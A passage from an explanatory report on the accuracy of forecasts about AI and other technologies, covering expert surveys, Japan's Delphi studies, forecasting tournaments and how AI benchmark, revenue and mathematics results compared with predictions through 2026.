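The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The researchers had apparently used one of eight columns describing how each forecaster had reached a prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of "expert" predictions in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding rested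 on an error.

As a result, the "expert" group included AI researchers who offered a hunch and journalists who had relied on researchers' opinions. The "non-expert" group included AI researchers who gave a model or an argument, along with most of the amateurs. Kurzweil, Good, Moravec, Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber appeared in both groups. Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, counted as an expert, but the AI theorist Marcus Hutter did not.

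The paper actually compared predictions that appealed to expert opinion with predictions made on some other basis. The similarity between the two groups isn't very informative, because the same person may explain a forecast on one occasion and simply state it on another.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field, using a wider window of 10 to 25 years. "AGI researchers" are those working specifically on general intelligence.

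| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 58 |

(The numbers of predictions are the ones that fit the percentages.)

The people with the least connection to the subject gave the latest dates, so the groups no longer look alike. But the samples are so small that if two AGI researchers had given later dates, that group's share in the 10-to-25-year window would have fallen from 54% to 38%.

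Armstrong still saw a tendency to choose 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", so this part of the original finding holds. But about two thirds of the predictions in that range came from AGI researchers and futurists. Among other AI researchers, who most resemble ESPAI's respondents, nearly three quarters of the predictions fell outside that range. The mislabeled column does not affect the finding that forecasters disagree widely or the test of the Maes-Garreau law.

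Many of the predictions are also not independent of each other. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and other unsuitable entries, which left 65. Muehlhauser found that 18 of these came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed on mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that the writer Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 5 came from the earliest AI scientists. People who have discussed the future with each other for years may well settle on similar dates, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. The search for predictions may also have favored this group, because a co-founder of MIRI belonged to it. People with contacts in mainstream machine learning might have found different predictions.

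### Why volunteered dates come early

Public predictions tend to be earlier than survey answers, even when similar people give both. AI Impacts compared several surveys with volunteered statements from people in the same fields.

| Survey | Median in survey | Median in similar public statements | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | +11 |
| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 |
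| AGI-09, AGI researchers | 2040 | 2033 | +7 |
| Bainbridge, mostly people outside AI | 2085 | 2062 | +23 |

In three other surveys, the median fell within the range of comparable statements. AI Impacts puts the overall gap at around a decade, while a separate analysis, AI Impacts (2015), puts it at less than a decade. The four differences in the table average about ten years, or about five without the Bainbridge survey.

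The true gap could also be larger than the recorded one. Someone who writes that AI will certainly exist by 2100 may expect it by 2050, but the collection records 2100. A survey avoids this problem if it asks for the year by which AI has a 50% chance of existing.

People who expect AI soon have more reason to speak, which is probably one cause of the gap. An author who expects human-level AI in ten years may feel a stronger duty to warn the public than one who expects it in a century. Publishers probably also prefer more alarming books. People also like to state opinions they think others don't share, though this should encourage very late forecasts as well as very early ones.

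Collectors can add to the bias by overlooking negative predictions. AI Impacts imagines ten people who write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, so a collector records five early predictions but nothing from the other five, who describe a world without it. The original database similarly included Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction, but left out Kapor's opposing bet that none would.

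Selection is another source of bias, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field. This bias should be strongest in AGI research, since someone who thinks AGI is two centuries away is unlikely to make a career of it. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts thinks this kind of selection makes experts' forecasts too early by decades, a much larger effect than the gap between statements and surveys. But AGI researchers might also expect AI sooner because they understand it better, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the difference in dates alone.

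The bias from who enters the field cannot explain much of the gap in the table, because AI Impacts compared people from similar fields. It also affects surveys such as ESPAI, since everyone ESPAI invites has already chosen to work on AI. ESPAI does remove much of the bias from who speaks and what gets published, because it reaches researchers who would never volunteer a date.

None of this is enough to excuse the pioneers. Adding ten years to Simon's forecast moves the deadline only to 1990.

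### Testing the receding horizon

The published predictions give only weak support to the idea that experts always put human-level AI about equally far away. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits, but most of the predictions date from within twenty years of each other, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. The six predictions from before 1980 were clearly more optimistic. All gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times, or (½)⁶.

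ESPAI provides a better test because AI researchers have answered the same questions in it since 2016. That year, they forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. If researchers always gave the same distance, the date would have moved to 2068 by the 2023 survey, but they gave 2047.

| Round | HLMI date if always 45 years away | Actual HLMI date | Years until HLMI | Years until FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
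| 2016 | 2061 | 2061 | 45 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2067 | 2060 | 38 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2068 | 2047 | 24 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2069 | 2042 | 18 | 74 |

Researchers' forecast of the time left until HLMI fell by 21 years between 2016 and 2023. It would have fallen by seven if they had kept to their original date. They kept almost exactly to that date through the 2022 survey, then moved it much earlier in the 2023 survey.

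The forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) followed a different pattern. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, more than four times the six years that passed, and then became much earlier over the next two rounds. The researchers were therefore not repeating a fixed number of years.

Over a longer period, the claim that the expected date keeps receding is closer to the truth, but the distance was nearer fifty years than twenty. The median answer in the 1972 poll was fifty years. The AI researchers Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 gave a median of 2062, also about fifty years ahead, so the expected date had moved back forty years in forty years. The samples and questions differed too much for the exact match to mean much, but ESPAI's first round gave a similar figure of 45 years.

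A constant distance doesn't have to be a sign of bias. Suppose human-level AI needs one crucial discovery, and a forecaster thinks it has the same chance, *h*, of happening in any given year. The chance that it happens within *n* years is

P = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If *h* is about 3.4%, the chance of the discovery reaches 50% after 20 years. If a year passes without it, the forecaster still expects even odds within the next 20 years, so the predicted date reasonably moves back. But this defense weakens with time, because on the same assumptions the chance of waiting 60 years without success is one in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Someone who started with this view in 1956 should have seriously doubted the 3.4% by 2016.

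The test also cannot show that ESPAI's newer dates are right. Researchers may have overreacted to ChatGPT, much as the pioneers seem to have overestimated what their early successes meant. The latest forecasts, 24 and 18 years away, also fall within the range of 16 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found to be popular, so a skeptic could argue that the researchers have only switched from one customary number of years to another.

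Later surveys can settle whether researchers are keeping to a fixed date or a fixed distance, but not quickly. A survey in 2034 will give 2042 for HLMI if they keep to that date, and 2052 if they keep putting it 18 years away. In a survey at the end of 2026, the two forecasts would be only two years apart, far less than the difference made by ESPAI's question format.

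## How accurate were earlier long-range forecasts of technology?

It is too early to score most forecasts of human-level AI, but experts have published thousands of dated predictions about other technologies, and many of those dates have passed. Judges who counted only clear successes usually found that fewer than half of the predictions came true. In Japan, which has the largest record of such predictions, about a quarter or less were clear successes, and about two thirds were at least partial successes. Predictions about computers and communications did better than most.

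### How a Delphi survey works

Many of these predictions come from Delphi surveys, in which experts answer questions over several rounds, see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds, and never debate face to face. Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes an early and influential survey they ran at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. They wanted experts to learn from each other's reasons without the social pressures of a meeting, where people are reluctant to abandon an opinion they have stated in public.

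Of about 150 people approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of those who answered were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people answered each one.

The breakthroughs panel began by listing inventions that its members considered urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the list to 49 items. In the second round, panelists divided their probability for each item among several periods, and the organizers used these answers to estimate the year when each person's cumulative probability reached 50%. For "reliable weather forecasts", the median year was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

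The organizers considered this a reasonable consensus, so in the third round they only invited people who strongly disagreed to explain why. They reworded some of the more contentious items. For example, "chemical control over heredity" became control over hereditary defects, and the range of the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1989–2015. Gordon and Helmer could only guess that the clearer wording caused the narrowing, because the panel was small and its membership had changed.

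Answers that converge are not necessarily more accurate. People may move toward the median because they have learned something, or because they don't want to stand out. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *第 10 回科学技術予測調査 「分野別科学技術予測」の詳細分析* that repeating the questions in Japan's tenth national survey narrowed the range of answers for about half the topics. The median date changed for only about a fifth of them, typically to a date two or three years later.

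Gordon and Helmer did not claim that their forecasts were reliable, and there seems to be no official score of their accuracy. Muehlhauser (2019) writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that, as far as he can tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies went back to check the forecasts.

### How many predictions came true

Japan's government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, asking between 1,300 and 2,500 experts in each of the first five rounds when hundreds of specific developments would happen. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) later had expert panels check which developments had come about. According to NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997), 26% of 588 developments from the 1971 survey had fully come about by 1996, 38% had partly come about, and 36% had not. For 549 developments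 from the 1976 survey, the figures were 21%, 42% and 37%.

The panels left out topics forecast for after 1996 unless they had already come true at least in part. This could make the forecasters look better than they were, but the effect was small. The 1971 experts had expected 560 topics to come true by 1995, and NISTEP's figures imply that about 26% of these did so fully and 64% at least partly.

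Each topic's date was the median of the experts' answers. If those medians were not biased early or late overall, roughly half the topics should have happened by their dates, and more than half after another decade. Of the topics that the 1971 survey dated to 1985 or earlier, only 38% had fully come true by 1996, so the experts were clearly too optimistic by that standard. If partial successes count, the figure is 77%, and the forecasts no longer look too optimistic.

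The figure people usually quote, from *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), is that about 70% of the topics in Japan's first five surveys have come true. It counts partial successes, and it also counts late ones because the assessors did not compare the forecast year with the actual year. *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (Institute for Future Engineering, 2023) also found that about 70% of 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys had come true, fully or partly.

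American forecasters have a similar record. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction from 1 (remarkable, and came true) to 5 (absurd). A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 (good, and came true) or better. About 45% passed, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

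The test was strict. If seven judges gave a prediction a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3 ("not yet"), the average was 2.125 and the prediction failed.

Kahn and Wiener still seem to have been very overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Muehlhauser reads this as odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If every item on the main list was more likely than 83%, they should have expected at least 83 of the 100 to come true. He grants that their intentions are somewhat unclear, since they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict the future.

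Older forecasts did no better. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true.

Ray Kurzweil's record depends heavily on who scores it. In a 1999 book he made predictions for 2009, and in 2010 he judged 115 of 147 (78%) entirely correct and only three wrong. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on AI predictions, asked volunteers to judge the 2009 predictions independently, and their verdicts were split roughly evenly between right and wrong. That is respectable for ten-year forecasts, many of them bold, but far below Kurzweil's own figure. Volunteers later rated more than half of the same book's predictions for 2019 plainly false.

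### Differences between fields

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's predictions into nine fields. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were correct, compared with about half or less in every other field. He attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when the relevant components were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper. A forecaster could assume this would continue and ask what people would do with much cheaper computing.

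The Japanese results show a smaller difference in the same direction. Information had the highest rate of full success among the five divisions of the 1971 survey, at 34%. Only 10% of transportation topics and 13% of energy topics had fully come true by 1996.

Even in computing, a cost trend helps only if cost is the main obstacle. Kurzweil relied on such trends more than almost anyone, and most of his twenty-year predictions still failed. Trends are even less useful when a forecast depends on a discovery. Experts in Japan's surveys have repeatedly forecast when doctors will be able to prevent cancer from spreading through the body. The wording changed a little between surveys, but the experts always expected the technique in about fifteen years. The 1976 survey gave 1993, the 1992 survey gave 2007 or 2011 depending on the panel, and the ninth survey, in 2009, gave 2023 for the technique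 and 2032 for general use.

Forecast dates often moved later like this. NISTEP compared 382 topics that appeared unchanged in both the fifth survey and the sixth, five years later. The average forecast date was 6.3 years later in the sixth survey, so the experts thought these developments were slightly further away than before. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because organizers could replace a topic with a more ambitious version when researchers made good progress on it, and the comparison left those topics out.

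Experts can also be far too cautious. Just before Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in February 1997, experts in the sixth survey predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015. Yokoo partly blames the Delphi method, because reporting the median hides the few people who expect a breakthrough.

### Does looking further ahead make forecasts worse?

In Japan's surveys, topics forecast for later dates were much less likely to have come true. Those topics also had less extra time before the assessment, so this doesn't prove that distant forecasts are worse. A topic forecast for 1982 could be fourteen years late and still count as a success in 1996, while one forecast for 1994 could be only two years late.

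Comparing the first two surveys avoids this problem. The panels assessed both in 1996, so topics with the same forecast date had the same amount of extra time. The only difference in timing is that the experts in the second survey were five years closer to the date.

| Forecast date | 1971 survey: fully true | 1971 survey: at least partly | 1976 survey: fully true | 1976 survey: at least partly |
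|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 or earlier | 38% | 77% | 40% | 87% |
| 1986–1990 | 20% | 59% | 28% | 71% |
| 1991–1995 | 9% | 35% | 16% | 54% |

Forecasts in the later survey were more accurate in every row. For topics dated to 1991–1995, experts looking 15 to 19 years ahead were right nearly twice as often as experts looking 20 to 24 years ahead. The two surveys covered different topics, so some of the improvement may come from easier questions, and the top row includes only 15 topics from the 1976 survey. But Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were also less accurate than those he made for 2009 in the same book, which suggests that accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead.

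### What becomes possible and what people use

Wise found that Americans' predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. For example, Kahn and Wiener forecast automated grocery and department stores. Kay (1998) wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* that these had become technically feasible, "but we don't want them". Kurzweil made a similar mistake when he predicted that by 2019 people would routinely communicate through virtual-reality displays in their glasses and contact lenses. Companies were selling virtual-reality headsets by then, but few people used them every day.

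Forecasters can also underestimate adoption. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) reviewed fifty years of American forecasts about factories. The integrated production systems of the 1980s fell short of expectations, while manufacturers took up the internet in the 1990s much faster than forecasters expected.

The Japanese data are less clear. In the information division of the 1971 survey, 43% of the 65 topics about technology had fully come true by 1996, compared with 20% of the 40 topics about meeting social and economic needs. If partial successes count, the order reverses, with 62% of the technology topics and 70% of the social and economic topics coming true. A new service usually reaches at least some people, so judges can nearly always find a partial success.

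The Japanese panels cited technical difficulty far more often than any other reason, including lack of demand, for a topic not coming true. Cost mattered more in transportation, energy and space than in other fields, and was sometimes the main obstacle. Predictions about use and effects have a worse record, but forecasters have also often been wrong about what engineers and scientists would manage to build.

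Experts don't always distinguish practical use from widespread use. In the sixth survey, the electronics, information and production panels expected portable translation machines to come into practical use in 2012 or 2013, while the health panel expected their widespread use in 2010. In the surveys' forecasts for geothermal power from hot rock, marine scientists put widespread use ten years earlier than energy and resources specialists put practical use. As with HLMI and FAOL in ESPAI, experts gave an earlier date for what looks like the harder milestone.

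### How two judges can disagree about one prediction

In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" for retrieving information would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser cites this as an example of a forecast too vague to score, because "wide access" might mean thousands, millions or billions of users.

Two judges can agree about every historical fact and still score the prediction differently, because they disagree about what "wide" means. Suppose one thinks thousands of users are enough. Librarians and researchers were searching commercial databases by telephone line in the 1970s, so this judge marks the prediction correct. The other thinks "wide" should mean a large share of the world's population. The internet did not reach a billion users until about 2005, so this judge marks the prediction wrong by at least fourteen years.

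Precise numbers reduce this problem but do not remove it. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, 4% above the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. That could count as an excellent result or a miss, depending on how much error the judge allows.

Scorers can also change a prediction's meaning when they collect it. Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins to check at least 400 old forecasts for *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). One entry in the study's data is a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It came from a RAND panel whose members each named the year when they thought the odds of this would reach 50%. The middle half of their answers fell between 1972 and 1988, and a quarter of the panelists named a later year. The entry therefore presents a range of opinions as a firm prediction that the panel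 never made.

Partial credit has an even larger effect. The assessments of Japan's first five surveys, each made about twenty years later, show how much.

| Survey | Fully true | Partly true | At least partly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 64% |
| 1976 | 21% | 42% | 63% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 71% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 71% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 68% |

(The 1976 row comes from NISTEP and the others from the Institute for Future Engineering. For the 1971 survey, NISTEP's later assessment gave 26% fully true, probably because more topics had come due by then.)

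The last column barely changes, while the share of full successes falls by almost two thirds. The mix of topics changed between surveys, so this fall doesn't mean that experts became worse at forecasting. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) found that short-term forecasts made up 24% of the topics in the first survey but less than 2% in the fifth. Topics about widespread use were also more common in later surveys, and judges find these hard to assess and often mark them as partly true.

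The panels were very generous in counting some forecasts as partial successes. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that came true more than five years early, all of which the panels rated only partly true. By the end of 2009, the panels had given partial credit for space tourism, for explaining how people age and using that knowledge in anti-aging therapy, and even for human efforts to balance the earth's heat budget.

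Strict scoring can be unfair too. In 1992, experts expected nearly every country to be connected by 2004 to an international network using ISDN, a digital telephone system. The panels counted this forecast as a failure because another technology had replaced ISDN. But by then people could exchange data with almost any country over the internet, so the experts had correctly predicted what people would be able to do, though not the technology they would use.

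Finally, people remember an unrepresentative sample of predictions. The four best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list were cheap worldwide communications, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. Quoting only these would make the two men look like excellent forecasters. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for days, human hibernation for months, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap and effective missile defense. Muehlhauser finds that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on similar selections, with optimists citing famous successes and skeptics citing famous failures.

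### Forecasts with probabilities

Even a fair count of hits and misses doesn't show how good a forecaster is. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but very overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Most old forecasts didn't include probabilities. They also usually lack a baseline, such as what educated non-experts guessed at the time, so we can't tell whether a correct prediction was impressive or obvious.

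The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a study that began in the 1980s. He asked experts on politics and economics to assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers to precise questions, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. He could then compare their accuracy with random guessing, which would be right a third of the time on a question with three options.

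The "long-term" results in Tetlock's 2005 book on this research mostly concern forecasts of three to five years, because few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by then. His later tournaments, which made superforecasters well known, used even shorter periods, mostly one to six months. People often cite the book as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. According to Muehlhauser, accuracy did fall toward chance over that time, but by less than he had assumed from hearing the claim.

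In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published results for 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about nuclear proliferation and changes to national borders. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders. Both subjects change slowly, so a forecaster could do well by expecting little to happen, whereas people who predict transformative technology expect large changes.

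## How accurate have recent AI forecasts been?

Since 2022, forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and how much money AI companies would make. The main exceptions are the heads of those companies, several of whom predicted workplace changes that came late or still haven't happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and experts, and 38 had known answers when the organizers checked the results. Four of those 38 were about AI benchmarks, including one on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

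| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four tests. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. Together they are only slightly stronger evidence for the experts' view of AI than any one result, which favors the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which greatly overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent.

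The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and so did the average member of the public.

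The organizers had hoped to learn whose views of the distant future to trust, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The superforecasters' errors on benchmarks therefore don't show that their lower estimates of AI risk are wrong. The organizers will have a more direct test in 2030, when they check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

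### Forecasts for 2025

A more optimistic group made more accurate forecasts over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, the online publication AI Digest asked people to forecast the year's progress, and 421 replied. Most found the survey through social media or the Digest's newsletter. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, much sooner than ESPAI's respondents. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

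| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

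The FrontierMath forecast was easier to make than its accuracy in the table suggests. OpenAI's model o3 scored 24% around the time of the survey, so respondents who knew this had less than half of the increase left to predict. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny.

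Forecasts of AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology were less accurate. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

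The median forecast can be accurate even when individual forecasters are far too confident. The computer scientist Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain various results by 2027. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right, which showed before 2027 that these readers were overconfident.

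### Why the benchmarks don't settle the argument about AGI

Epoch AI also split the Digest's respondents by when they expected HLMI. Those who expected it by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly, or because they think scores will rise quickly without bringing AI much closer to doing whole jobs. A year of fast progress on benchmarks counts against the first reason. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Lifland and Erdil disagree largely about what high scores mean.

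Suppose two people both predict that AI will score 40% on FrontierMath. One thinks AI will be able to replace most office workers three years after it masters such tests, and the other thinks it will take thirty years. The 40.7% result fits both views equally well. To judge between them, we need evidence about something they predict differently, such as how much work companies hand over to AI without checking it.

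The Digest's respondents also had timelines too similar for a strong test. Because 90% of them expected HLMI by 2040, the "late" group mostly expected it in the 2030s. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about people who expect it in 2100.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups, including his own, with actual progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders expected developments slightly too early. Todd suggests that developments they predicted in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

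Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, joined LEAP's panel in August 2025. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists expected, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The Digest's respondents answered more than half a year before Todd, and their forecast for 2025 was more accurate than his for 2026.

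He gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its old pace, and he misjudged how scores rise. If AI improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds of solving a problem. A forecaster who sees a gain of two points and predicts another two will guess far too low once the score reaches the middle of the scale, where the same progress adds the most points.

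Revenue is harder for companies to inflate than a test score, and forecasters underestimated that too.

| Annualized revenue | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (AI Digest median) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

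*AI 2027* described a deliberately fast scenario but still forecast too little revenue, though Todd estimates that overall progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline favors Todd's conclusion. If revenue reaches $100 billion in July, a forecast of $90 billion by December is already too low, but a forecast of $300 billion can't be marked wrong until the year ends. Any count made in October will therefore find more forecasts that were too low than too high. This can't explain the errors in forecasts for 2025, because their deadlines had passed. LEAP's respondents, for instance, mostly expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of that year, and the figure was 5.7%.

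### The length of tasks AI can finish

LEAP's forecasts for METR's time horizon quickly went out of date. When LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest software tasks that any AI model had been shown to complete with 80% success were ones that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

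The experts' forecast amounts to a doubling about every seven months:

doublings = log₂(3.4 / 1.5) ≈ 1.2, over 8.4 months

METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year starting from the April record, or 12 hours starting from Mythos. The first figure, which is close to the six hours Todd had predicted, is probably the fairer projection because Mythos was an unusually large jump.

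METR published its newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so a new score is not strictly comparable with the one LEAP's panelists were forecasting. Estimates based on models' general test scores also put horizons well above the panel's medians. Naam compares such estimates with data from inside two companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and his ratios imply 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. Unless those estimates are far off, all three of LEAP's medians were too low.

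In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend from the easier range will overestimate progress in the harder one.

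### Dates for particular tasks

ESPAI's forecasts for individual tasks can be checked over a longer period. In the 2016 survey, AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing high-school essays by 2026, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* notes that AI began doing so about four years sooner. Respondents also expected folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds to be among the first tasks AI mastered, but it had mastered neither by then. Across all 32 tasks, Asterisk judged the forecasts "just right".

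In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave at least even odds that AI could do several harder tasks by 2028, including downloading a large language model and fine-tuning it without help. RE-Bench contains similar problems, such as fine-tuning the older model GPT-2, and by the end of 2025 the best AI system scored higher on it than human experts. If we accept RE-Bench as a substitute for the fine-tuning task, the researchers' date was about two years too late.

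The forecasts were much further off in mathematics. In the 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Todd reports that AI solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026.

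A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, followed two months later. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's AI model Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

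In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs a new insight, so nobody could predict when it would be solved. The specialists were surprised. Jonathan Keating of Oxford called the proof of a weaker version in October a "colossal shock" and the full result "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

A median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026. If the chance of success were the same every year and reached 50% after 29 years, the chance of success within the first two years would be

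1 − (½)^(2/29) ≈ 5%

Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. One unlikely event is weak evidence of a bad forecast, because events with a 5% chance happen often. But the Olympiad gold, FrontierMath and hundreds of other solved problems add to that evidence, so researchers had probably misunderstood how hard mathematics is for AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to expect this, and Gary Marcus dismissed his July 2025 prediction as "pure fantasy".

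### Predictions that came late

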